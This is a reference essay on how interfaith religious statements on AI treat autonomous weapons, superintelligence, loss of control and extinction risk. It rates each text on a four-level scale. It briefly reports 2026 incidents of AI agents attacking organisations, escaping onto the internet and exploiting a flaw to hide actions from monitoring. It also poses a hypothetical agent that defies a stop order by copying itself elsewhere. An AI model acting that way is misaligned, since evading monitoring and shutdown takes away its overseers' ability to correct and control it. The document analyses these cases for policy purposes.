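# How interfaith statements on AI treat advanced AI and catastrophic risk

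## What interfaith AI statements are and how to tell which risks they address

An interfaith statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text that representatives of two or more religions adopt or sign together. Such statements date back to 2014, when leaders of several faiths asked governments to ban weapons that choose their own targets. Later signatories addressed biased software, the protection of children and, from 2025, AI more capable than any human being. Most of the texts are short. The signatories set out a shared belief about human dignity, list their concerns and close with requests to governments, companies or fellow believers. These requests are not legally binding. The convener, the body that organises the meeting, usually also drafts the text.

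Readers can easily misjudge what the signatories of an interfaith AI statement agreed to, because writers often use that label for quite different documents and some stock phrases, especially "human control", have several meanings.

### Four kinds of document

The *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* is an interfaith statement in the strict sense, because people of different religions signed the same request. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International planned to launch it at a United Nations weapons meeting in Geneva in November 2014 (PAX, 2014). By the following May, the signatories included Archbishop Desmond Tutu, the Latin Patriarch of Jerusalem, a Theravada Buddhist monk and a Dutch rabbi (PAX, 2015). A reader can treat the request as common ground among the signatories, but not necessarily among their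 religions, because one monk, for example, cannot commit all of Theravada Buddhism to a position.

Religious authorities also write about AI on behalf of their own tradition alone. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from the Christian belief that God created people in his image, and it did not need other religions' agreement. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) is also a single-tradition document. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, describes a papal text on AI as "not a document for Catholics alone". Its audience is indeed wider, but no other religion's leaders signed it.

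Some religious leaders also sign secular statements. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti among the signatories, along with computer scientists, actors and a retired admiral. Within weeks almost 65,000 people had signed, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Only a handful of them were clergy, and their signatures show what they think as individuals but are weak evidence of agreement between faiths.

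A religious body can also contribute to a declaration by hosting the meeting where others adopt it, but hosting alone does not make the body a signatory. In July 2026 the Vatican lent its grounds at Castel Gandolfo to about 200 scientists, former heads of state, AI experts and religious leaders, who adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) described the Vatican as a "moral convenor".

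Sources often confuse who issued a statement. ABP Live's opinion piece *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* describes the pope's encyclical as "accompanied by the Rome Declaration", although the two documents were issued two months apart and had different authors. Calvin University's catalogue entry *About Joint Statement on AI Ethics* lists "Vatican/Rome Summit on AI Ethics" as the publisher of a statement that Jewish and Christian leaders signed in Rome in October 2025. The American Security Foundation organised both the event and the statement, according to EPPC (2025), a Washington think tank whose president signed it. Someone who relied on the catalogue would credit the Vatican with a position on superintelligence that it did not take there.

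Some documents change category or are hard to classify. The Rome Call for AI Ethics of 2020 began as a Vatican initiative with technology companies and became an interfaith text when leaders of other religions signed it. *Fraternity in the age of AI* is an appeal by experts "from many different nations, backgrounds and faiths", but they wrote as an independent roundtable, so it does not meet the strict definition of an interfaith statement.

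### The risks, from present harms to extinction

Present harms are harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, deception, surveillance, job loss and harm to children. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reported that Kristine Torjesen, president of the Christian science organisation BioLogos, gave the example of facial recognition that helps the authorities find and arrest members of religious minorities. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, raise separate worries about killing and who is responsible for it.

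The remaining terms mostly concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and what may follow it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing their own more capable successors with little or no human work. Part of the worry is that each model, being better at AI research than the last, would speed up work on the next and leave people less time to test it.

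Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. Extinction risk is the extreme case, in which humanity ends.

None of these implies the others. A faulty AI warning system could lead a government to launch nuclear missiles, causing a catastrophe without superintelligence or a machine that resisted its operators. A company might also lose control of a system that then does only modest damage. Specialists divide along similar lines. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes an April 2026 conference in California where more than 100 experts discussed a "gaping disconnect" in thinking about AI risk. One camp sees AI as a possible source of human extinction or loss of control. The organisers were mainly concerned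 with how powerful AI tools affect the older dangers of nuclear war, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and pandemics. Asking whether a religious statement deals with catastrophic AI risk is therefore too coarse, and each risk needs a separate answer.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

During 2026 AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, began attacking real organisations. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI halted the development of new models for a time. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a second halt in September. A research model had used a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and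 by late that month it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI could still stop its agents, and did, so this was not a full loss of control, but agents that can act unobserved are harder to stop.

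Some of the people building these systems want to go slower. In late July more than 1,300 developers and executives signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that they "could be close to automating AI research" and might then lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate pace. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) called that request vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower development in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that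 advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Smaller-scale research inside Anthropic still continues, UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. President Donald Trump had said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Religious leaders who sign a text on AI now are either taking a side in this dispute or choosing to stay out of it.

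### Four levels of treatment

This reference uses its own four-level scale to compare texts that different people wrote years apart. Each rating covers one risk in one text. The interfaith statement against autonomous weapons published by the World Council of Churches (2021) contains an example of each level.

| Level | What counts | Example from the 2021 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing in the text bears on the risk | Human extinction |
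| General wording | A phrase broad enough to cover the risk, with no sign that the signatories had it in mind | Loss of control, which "firm limits on emerging technologies" could cover |
| Named | The signatories identify the risk | Machine learning that repeats existing biases |
| Measure requested | The signatories ask someone to do, or not do, something about the risk | Fully autonomous weapons, for which they ask a pre-emptive ban |

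The hardest distinction is between naming a risk and using general wording that could cover it. A workable test is whether a reader who had never heard of the risk would learn of it from the passage. For example, such a reader would not learn from "firm limits on emerging technologies" that an AI system might resist being switched off.

Only the signed text counts in judging which risks a statement addresses. In the press release for the superintelligence statement, Hardin mentions "even the possibility of human extinction", but the sentence he gives as the full statement does not mention extinction. The statement therefore counts as requesting a measure on superintelligence, but not as addressing extinction. Two signatories, Stuart Russell and Mark Beall, mention extinction in separate quotations as a danger that AI developers or researchers warn of, but nobody else signed those quotations.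 Passing comparisons do not count either. The 2014 declaration likens autonomous weapons to the nuclear weapon, as something humanity would wish it had prevented, but this does not make it a statement about nuclear war.

The scale is crude, at least in that it puts a request to "work towards a ban" on the same level as a demand for a prohibition with stated conditions for lifting it. It also doesn't measure sincerity or influence.

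### Three meanings of "human control"

Christian Daily's headline for the Jewish-Christian statement of October 2025 was "AI must remain under human control". The signatories wrote that believers, companies and governments should ensure that AI remains "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". On its own, this wording could mean at least three things.

It could mean that a person answers for what a product does. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, somebody at the bank has to explain the refusal and correct it. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* reports that the Rome Call's principles include accountability in this sense. The software may be bad, but it isn't resisting anyone, and the usual remedies are audits, disclosure and liability.

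In texts about weapons, control means that a person decides on each use of force. The signatories of 2021 asked states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", and fifteen Christian, Buddhist and Muslim organisations used the same term in Pax Christi International's *Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023). Pope Leo says lethal decisions must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). The adjectives matter because an officer who has seconds to approve a target picked by a machine may understand nothing about it. How much understanding is enough remains unsettled. Participants at the Castel Gandolfo meeting kept returning to the difficulty of defining the term, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial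 Intelligence and Nuclear War*.

The phrase can also mean that people can stop a system that resists correction. Altman had this in mind when he warned that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced. Accountability does not help much with this, since a company can be fully liable for a system it cannot switch off. A human veto over each missile strike does not help either if the system is not a weapon.

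Readers can usually tell which meaning applies from the surrounding text, especially from who is supposed to control what and what remedy the signatories want. The Rome Declaration covers the three meanings in separate passages: developers should be liable for their models, no automated system should take the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and nobody should start fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to halt it.

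The October 2025 statement is harder to classify. Its much-quoted sentence about human control appears near discussion of accuracy, transparency, privacy, independent evaluation and safeguards for children, all of which point to accountability for products. Later, the signatories declare that "we must not develop superintelligence until we agree it is safe, controllable", and wanted by the public. "Controllable" there can only sensibly mean that people can restrain the system. On loss of control, the sentence about human control therefore counts as general wording, but the later passage raises the statement to a requested measure. Without that passage, the text would have been about present harms, and Christian Daily could still have run the same headline.

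## Dignity, fairness and transparency: the Rome Call and the Hiroshima texts

The Rome Call for AI Ethics discusses discrimination, privacy and unexplainable decisions in some detail, but it does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. In July 2024 a multi-faith meeting in Hiroshima produced two further texts, an addendum on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) and an appeal about war, which covers weapons. Neither text addresses superintelligence or loss of control.

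The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies the ethics of medicine and technology, issued the Rome Call and signed it in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed at the Vatican in January 2023. Archbishop Justin Welby signed for the Church of England on 30 April 2024, as Light of Truth reported. Sixteen more signatories, including Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders, signed in Hiroshima that July. The copy in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) has a new preface but keeps the 2020 text almost word for word, so the later signatories endorsed wording written more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

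The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), the organisers' release of 10 July, argues that because 85 percent of people identify with a religious tradition and leaders of all major religions have signed the Call, the Call is "representative of most people on the planet". This doesn't follow, since nobody asked those people. The signatures do show that leaders from very different traditions found nothing in the Call to object to.

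On the four-level scale, the three texts come out as follows.

| Risk | Rome Call (2020) | Hiroshima Addendum (2024) | Hiroshima Appeal (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Measure requested | Measure requested | Named |
| Autonomous weapons | General wording | Silent | Measure requested |
| Nuclear war | General wording | Silent | Measure requested |
| Superintelligence | General wording | Silent | Silent |
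| Loss of control | General wording | General wording | General wording |
| Extinction | Silent | Silent | General wording |

A wish that AI serve "the good of humanity" does not count as general wording here, because some version of it appears in all three texts and it would cover every risk equally.

### The Rome Call's six principles

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) states each of its six principles in a line or two, after several pages that explain the harms they address. Transparency means that AI systems must "in principle" be explainable, which protects people who cannot find out why a machine made a decision about them. The *Rome Call* also says that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. Inclusion concerns people the technology might leave behind, such as elderly people who need offline services. Responsibility concerns the conduct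 of those who design and deploy AI. Impartiality addresses bias, and the *Rome Call* takes its list of forbidden grounds of discrimination, from race to religion, from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Reliability covers systems that malfunction, and the last principle, security and privacy, covers unsafe systems and the misuse of personal data.

The signatories also wanted a "duty of explanation" considered, and new regulation for technologies with a higher risk of affecting human rights, giving facial recognition as their example. The Call gets its highest mark for this request. Facial recognition is a serious present harm, but the choice of example suggests that the drafters were not looking at much graver dangers in 2020.

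Pope Francis (2023) kept to the same concerns in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*, given when he received the Jewish and Muslim signatories. He warned of discriminatory uses of AI against "the most fragile and excluded" and gave the example of asylum seekers, whose future he did not want an algorithm to decide.

A few phrases in the Call come nearer to advanced AI. The most striking is the hope that technology will support human beings, who should not be "gradually replaced by technologies that behave like rational actors". Taken alone, this could describe a superintelligence, since much of researchers' worry about loss of control is about systems that pursue goals as a rational actor would, and do so better than people. But the sentence goes on to say that such technologies are "in no way human", a point about the nature of machines that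 leaves open how capable or dangerous they might become. The Vatican's RenAIssance Foundation, which now promotes the Call, reads the phrase in more ordinary terms. Its page *The call* describes the concern as the "gradual replacement of people in the workplace". Its home page refers more broadly to technology replacing "human genius and creativity", but this is still not a warning about machines that outperform and overrule people. On a generous reading, the phrase counts as general wording on superintelligence.

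Another promising sentence is that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". It comes from a short form of the principles that the RenAIssance Foundation publishes, not from the official 2020 text. The Hiroshima copy prints both versions. In the official version, designers and deployers "must proceed with responsibility", a duty that applies while they build. The short form requires only that someone answer for the result, which is human control in the sense of accountability, not the power to stop a machine.

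The Rome Call's principles on reliability and security are less relevant to catastrophic risk than their names suggest. The official principle on reliability is a single clause stating that AI systems "must be able to work reliably", and it does not specify what they should reliably do. The principle on security also covers the privacy of users, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of data breaches and intruders. Either principle could be stretched to cover a system that escapes its operators, so the Call counts as having general wording on loss of control.

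The Rome Call's passage on the duty of explanation is easily missed, but it could be the most relevant to catastrophic risk. It says people should be able to understand the decision criteria of "AI-based algorithmic agents" and also "their purpose and objectives". Read strictly, this is very demanding, because developers would have to establish what a system is actually aiming at, including any aim they did not intend. A developer who could do that would have gone a long way towards preventing loss of control. The next sentence is more modest, saying that the devices should give individuals information on the logic behind decisions. The passage seems to be meant for a person whose application has been rejected rather than an engineer with a deceptive model.

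The Rome Call addresses war only in a subordinate clause, where AI systems are to act as "tools to build and maintain international peace". The clause is relevant to autonomous weapons and nuclear war but names neither. The Call does not mention extinction.

At the 2023 signing, Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel said that without moral guidance from the Creator, human creativity would pose "an existential danger" to humanity, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI Ethics* (2023). This was his own speech, so it does not change the marks. The danger he described comes from people who innovate without moral guidance, and it would exist whether or not machines resist correction.

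### The Hiroshima Addendum on generative AI

By 2024 ChatGPT and its rivals were in wide use, and the organisers prepared a supplement to the Rome Call, the Addendum. Their June announcement, the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), said that Paolo Benanti would present it and that it would become "an integral part" of the Call. The news agency Religion News Service reported that he presented the Hiroshima Appeal. But the organisers' release from the first day of the meeting, also titled the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), says he presented the Addendum, as does McLellan (2024) in *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*. The organisers are the better authority on their own programme. The discrepancy matters somewhat because crediting the Appeal to a papal adviser would make it look like a Vatican text, when four partners of different faiths presented it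 together.

Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* applies each of the six principles to generative AI and is most specific about deception. Under transparency, it says that whatever a machine generates "must be immediately recognizable to each user", however lifelike it is. In practice that means labelling synthetic pictures, voices and text. Under accountability, it cites the false news that spread during the pandemic and recent elections, and calls for standards to certify the source and authenticity of digital content. It also calls for a dependable way to trace the origin and history of images, video and audio, which engineers call provenance. This would let an investigator find out where a video came from and who altered it, which a label alone does not show.

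These are requests for actual measures, and they are more concrete than anything in the 2020 list. They also changed the meaning of accountability. The corresponding principle in the Call concerned the people who design and deploy machines, and it came closest of the principles to addressing who is in charge of an AI system. For generative AI, the Addendum applies the principle to the history of a piece of content, such as who made a picture.

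The Addendum says less about the other four principles. Inclusion becomes respect for the world's cultures, traditions and languages. Impartiality means that generated content must not repeat or amplify existing biases. Under reliability, the Addendum asks for "special attention to the reliability and robustness of these systems" because of their effect on society. Robustness normally means that a system keeps working properly when it meets unusual inputs or an attack. A specialist could take it to include continuing to accept correction, but other readers would not, so the Addendum has only general wording on loss of control. Under security and privacy, it acknowledges "the great power of these systems" but infers from it only a duty to protect users.

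The Hiroshima Addendum does not ask developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, or to limit how capable the models become. It also does not mention systems that act on their own, the help that a model might give to someone making a biological weapon, autonomous weapons, or human extinction. It treats generative AI as a source of content, and the risk as content that is false, biased or unlabelled. Most users in 2024 would have recognised that description. It fits the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later much less well, because they were dangerous for what they did on other people's computers.

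The drafters could have known that others were worried about AI causing human extinction. On 30 May 2023, more than thirteen months before Hiroshima, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI CEO, Others Back Warning Of Advanced AI 'Extinction' Risk*, and Microsoft was a founding signatory of the Rome Call.

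The Rome Call's silence on these risks in 2020 is weak evidence of anything, since few people outside specialist circles were discussing them then. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the Addendum's silence in 2024. Its narrow focus on generative AI might explain the omission, since extinction is a question about AI in general, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building generative models when their leaders signed the warning. The drafters may also have judged the risk too speculative, too divisive or outside their competence. The organisers did not give a reason in their releases.

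### The Hiroshima Appeal and the pope's message

Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Appeal* begins with the atomic bomb of 1945 as an example of what happens when states put a leading-edge technology to military use. It then turns to the present, describing attacks by lethal autonomous weapons as reportedly taking place on various battlefields and objecting that such attacks happen without human judgment. It also warns of "a real danger" that states will leave the use of nuclear weapons to the judgment of AI.

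The Appeal makes a stronger demand about nuclear weapons than about AI. It calls for an end to all use of nuclear weapons and for their "total abolition". On autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear decisions, it asks the countries concerned and the United Nations to "take the steps necessary" as quickly as possible, without saying what the steps are. This barely counts as a requested measure, because a government could satisfy it with a treaty, a code of conduct or another round of talks. Abolition would also end the danger of AI launching nuclear weapons, but the Appeal gives states that intend to keep their arsenals no guidance on where to exclude AI from the chain of command.

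They closed by asking for a worldwide commitment that AI should serve humanity's good alone, and that people should avoid "its use to harm or destroy life". The word "use" addresses the request to people who direct AI to kill. When people have lost control of a system, nobody is using it in the ordinary sense. The sentence is broad enough to count as general wording on loss of control, but it mainly suggests misuse. The drafters touched on extinction only in passing, saying that the Rome Call should help to ensure "the sustainability of the human race", and they did not say what might threaten it.

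It is also a little uncertain who endorsed the Appeal. The Appeal is written in the name of "all of us who came together", a group that included members of the Japanese parliament and people from business. However, the organisers reported a signing ceremony only for the Rome Call, and said that four partners presented the Appeal: Religions for Peace Japan, the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's interfaith commission, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Pontifical Academy for Life. It is safest to read it as a joint text of those four bodies.

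Pope Francis took a firmer position on autonomous weapons than the Appeal's drafters did. In *Message of the Holy Father for the "AI Ethics for Peace" Meeting*, Francis (2024) repeated what he had told the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, a month earlier. He said that states should reconsider these weapons and "ultimately ban their use", because no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He told the participants that it was crucial to remind the world of this "united as brothers and sisters". The Appeal they issued on 10 July expresses concern about the weapons but does not call for a ban. The drafters may well have finished their text before they saw the message, so the omission does not show that anyone in Hiroshima rejected a ban. Still, the request for a ban came from one religious leader and cannot be attributed to the eleven religions at the meeting.

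The Appeal, however, demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons. Francis's message called the choice of Hiroshima symbolically important but did not mention the weapons.

Beyond weapons, he wrote that people must keep "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs", and that humanity would have no hopeful future if it came to depend on the choices of machines. This is the closest anything from the meeting comes to discussing loss of control, but he was worried about people handing over decisions they ought to make themselves. A judge who always follows the software's recommendation has given up control in this sense, even though she could still switch the software off. AI researchers worry about a different loss of control, which begins when people try to switch a system off and can't.

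According to Religion News Service, the participants chose to emphasise how AI could contribute to peace and a more ethical world "rather than focus on AI's potential apocalyptic threat". IBM's head of AI ethics, Francesca Rossi, said that the people of Hiroshima had "turned the narrative around" and that the Call's signatories hoped to do the same for AI. The opening speeches fit this description. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, called AI "a great tool with unlimited possibilities of application", and Rabbi Weisz said that it strengthens faith in God. The description also fits the Addendum, but it fits the Appeal less well, since the Appeal expresses "grave concerns" about machines that kill and about nuclear launch. The participants set aside the possibility that AI itself becomes the threat, which is easy to do if one thinks of AI as a tool.

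### Whether stronger demands follow from general duties

A defender of these texts can reply that this criticism expects the wrong thing of them, because principles are meant to outlast the technology of their day. The Universal Declaration does not mention facial recognition either, yet the Rome Call could use the Declaration to argue against discriminatory algorithms. Similarly, someone who accepts that AI must be reliable, secure and in responsible hands has already accepted the premises for much stronger demands, and can draw the conclusions when new dangers appear.

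The texts offer good evidence for this view. The Addendum starts from a one-line principle of transparency and arrives at labels for synthetic media, which the 2020 text does not mention. It calls governance "an ongoing and iterative process". Francis started from human dignity and concluded that a class of weapons should be banned. Benanti's idea of "algorethics", building ethical values into algorithms from the design stage, is also more ambitious than a list of present harms. According to the RenAIssance Foundation, he called at the 2023 signing for a language that could turn moral values into "something computable for the machine". AI safety researchers work on a closely related problem, how to make a system pursue what people actually value.

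To test the limits of the defence, suppose a company runs an AI agent on a long programming task. An engineer orders it to stop, but the agent, whose training rewarded it for finishing tasks, copies itself to another server and keeps working. What can someone who relies only on the Rome Call say about this?

The Rome Call's principles apply to much of the company's conduct. If the company released the agent without checking that it would stop on command, it did not "proceed with responsibility". The agent's escape to another server is a breach of security, even if the drafters were probably thinking of outside intruders. And if the company could not say what the agent's real objectives were, it did not meet the duty of explanation. The principle of reliability is less helpful, because an agent that gets through an interruption and completes its task is reliable by one common standard. The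 agent violates the principle only if a reliable system must also stop when people tell it to, but that requirement was supposed to follow from the principle.

The defence fails when the company has to decide what to do next. Suppose its engineers report that they can make such escapes rare but cannot rule them out. One executive wants to release the agent with close monitoring. Another wants to stop building more capable agents until the problem is solved. Both can quote the Rome Call in good faith, since both proposals offer responsibility and security, though the second offers more. The six principles don't settle which executive is right. A red line would, for example that nobody should deploy a system that its operators cannot dependably shut down. The signatories could have written that in a sentence, without any engineering, much as Francis did for autonomous weapons.

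Even for present harms, stating a value is often easier than putting it into practice. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) examined recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and shopping sites. He concluded that building ethics into their design is necessary but inadequate, because they put users' attention ahead of their well-being. He argued for regulation and education as well. Machidon was not writing about loss of control, but if the principles fall short with a familiar product whose harms researchers have studied for years, it is hard to be confident that they will produce the right rule for a new one.

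It also matters who works out the implications. When Salesforce signed the Call in October 2025, Monsignor Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said the task was to translate ethics into practice. He called companies like Salesforce "ideally positioned" to develop the concrete solutions, according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025). Salesforce's products include Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, the kind of system in the example. The announcement lists the same six principles and does not mention shutdown or the Addendum. In 2026 the foundation reported that Benanti would join a UNESCO roundtable on agentic AI, but its news page shows no revision of the principles to cover such agents.

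## Autonomous weapons: interfaith campaigns since 2014

The Interfaith Declaration of 2014 called on all governments to work towards a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, and gave five reasons. Religious leaders made this request more than five years before the Vatican issued the Rome Call. Two later interfaith texts, from 2021 and 2023, kept some of the reasons but changed the request. On the four-level scale, all three texts request a measure on autonomous weapons. None of them mentions superintelligence, loss of control or extinction.

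More than 70 religious leaders and organisations had signed the declaration by its launch in Geneva on 13 November 2014, according to PAX (2014). PAX's list from May 2015 has just over 100 individuals and 30 entries for organisations, one of which stands for 17 national sections of Pax Christi. The signatories came from places as far apart as South Sudan, Iraq, Indonesia, Tonga and Brazil, but nearly all the individuals were Christians. Besides the rabbi and the Buddhist monk, the clearest exception was Sayed Jawad al-Khoei, who headed a Muslim foundation in London. Organisations such as Religions for Peace and Zen Peacemakers Aotearoa added some religious breadth, but the list is mainly evidence of agreement among churches.

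PAX, which co-founded the secular coalition Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, presented the declaration as part of that campaign. This probably explains why an atheist could accept most of the declaration's arguments unchanged.

### The five arguments of 2014

The signatories predicted that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to distinguish properly between combatants and civilians" and would not understand human motives. Such weapons would then break the law of war's rules of distinction, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and proportionality, which forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain.

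A prediction about technology is a risky basis for a permanent ban on autonomous weapons. Machines don't panic, tire or want revenge, and if their software came to mistake fewer civilians for fighters than soldiers do, that would be a reason to use them. *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a statement by the global Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International, acknowledges that states reluctant to support a ban argue this way. The organisation replies by asking whether those states would accept an enemy using such weapons on their own people. This tests a government's sincerity but doesn't answer the argument about precision, since people under attack would presumably still prefer the weapon that makes fewer mistakes.

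The Holy See, which represents the pope in diplomacy, gave a better reply in a paper for the UN talks in November 2026. According to the summary in RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, proportionality requires interpretation, good faith and prudent judgement. Engineers can measure how often a machine mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but not how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, because there is no agreed answer to check the machine against. The reply works for proportionality but much less well for distinction, where there is usually a correct answer.

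The signatories argued that nobody could be held accountable for a wrongful killing. A robot feels no guilt and cannot go to prison, and they held that the programmer, manufacturer and commander would also escape legal responsibility. The claim about the robot is hard to dispute, but the one about people is weaker because states write the law and could make commanders liable for whatever their weapons do. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the law of war already applies to these weapons.

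A defender of the declaration can answer that liability is fair only when people could have foreseen the harm. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. A court that convicted the commander of murder would be punishing him for a killing he neither chose nor expected. But it could convict him of recklessness for releasing a weapon whose behaviour he couldn't predict, which would close much of the gap in accountability. In its paper, the Holy See asks that those who design, train, authorise and use the weapons answer for them, with documented roles and operating logs. This request would be pointless if no one could be held responsible.

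A liability statute gives a court someone to punish, but it doesn't settle the moral question of who did the killing. Kolade Fadahunsi, a Nigerian Methodist minister who had signed the declaration, raised that question at a UN side event in 2024. The World Council of Churches' *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons* reports that he asked "who is responsible to carry this sin?" if a machine kills without human control.

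The signatories also expected leaders to go to war more readily once machines took the risks in place of their own soldiers. Remotely piloted drones have the same effect, because troops are just as safe when a pilot steers a drone from an office as when the drone steers itself. Tomasi (2013), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Silvano M. Tomasi*, told a UN meeting on behalf of the Holy See that drones and lethal autonomous weapons "share much the same humanitarian implications". The signatories' argument therefore supports restraint in remote warfare generally. Autonomy does seem, to a degree, to remove a limit that remote control leaves in place, since pilots are scarce and autonomy lets a state launch thousands of drones without training thousands of people, but the signatories did not argue this.

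The argument from dignity is the most religious of the five. The signatories called robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life" and held that a machine should never make such a grave decision. They did not explain why, but Holy See diplomats later did. According to Vatican News (2024), Archbishop Ettore Balestrero distinguished a choice, which an algorithm can produce, from a decision, which involves weighing values and duties. The Holy See's 2026 paper adds that moral judgement involves "recognizing others as people" (quoted in Payne, *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*). On this view, people killed by an autonomous weapon suffer a particular wrong because nobody considered whether they should die.

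A sceptic will point out that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and that human soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred, which shows little more respect. The usual answer is that a person chose where to aim the shell and can explain that choice, and that a hateful soldier could have held back. This difference is real but smaller than the signatories implied, because gunners often know very little about the people they kill.

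Finally, the signatories wanted states to act before anyone used the weapons. Governments had banned landmines and cluster munitions only after seeing what they did to civilians, but "fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist", the 2014 declaration said. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than one on landmines, which inspectors can count. Whether a drone waits for a person's approval may depend on software that its owner can change after an inspection. According to Anews, public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

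Supporters of a ban can reply that even an imperfect one discourages open sales and boasting, and gives officers a reason to refuse. The logs that the Holy See wants would help investigators if states handed them over, but none of these measures would catch someone determined to cheat. The case for acting early has also weakened somewhat with time. By August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross still hadn't confirmed any use of autonomous weapons in battle, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, but states were already developing them.

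### What remains if the machines become accurate

Suppose an army builds an autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes about civilians than its best soldiers do, parliament has made commanders fully liable for its errors, and inspectors can verify how it works. How much of the declaration's case would be left?

The argument about distinction would no longer apply, and only Fadahunsi's question would remain of the argument about accountability. The worry that leaders will start wars more easily would remain, and might even grow, because leaders would be more tempted to use a clean weapon. But that worry would apply equally to an accurate drone with a human pilot, so it would give no reason to ban autonomy in particular. The case for banning early depends on having some other reason for a ban. Only the dignity argument would still be an objection to the weapon's autonomy, because it doesn't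 depend on the weapon performing badly.

In May 2014, Archbishop Tomasi told the UN talks that autonomous weapons have a deficit "which cannot be addressed only by respecting the rules" of the law of war (Tomasi, 2014, *Archbishop Tomasi*). The Holy See repeated the point in 2026, when it said that obeying the law does not settle the prior question of whether anyone may delegate lethal force.

The argument has a drawback that the interfaith texts don't discuss. If the machine killed fewer civilians, a state that refused on principle to use it would be accepting extra deaths so that a person makes each decision. This may be acceptable to someone who believes that certain ways of killing are wrong regardless of how many people die, but not to someone who mainly wants fewer deaths. For the latter, the case against autonomous weapons depends on how well they perform.

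### The plea of 2021 and the call of 2023

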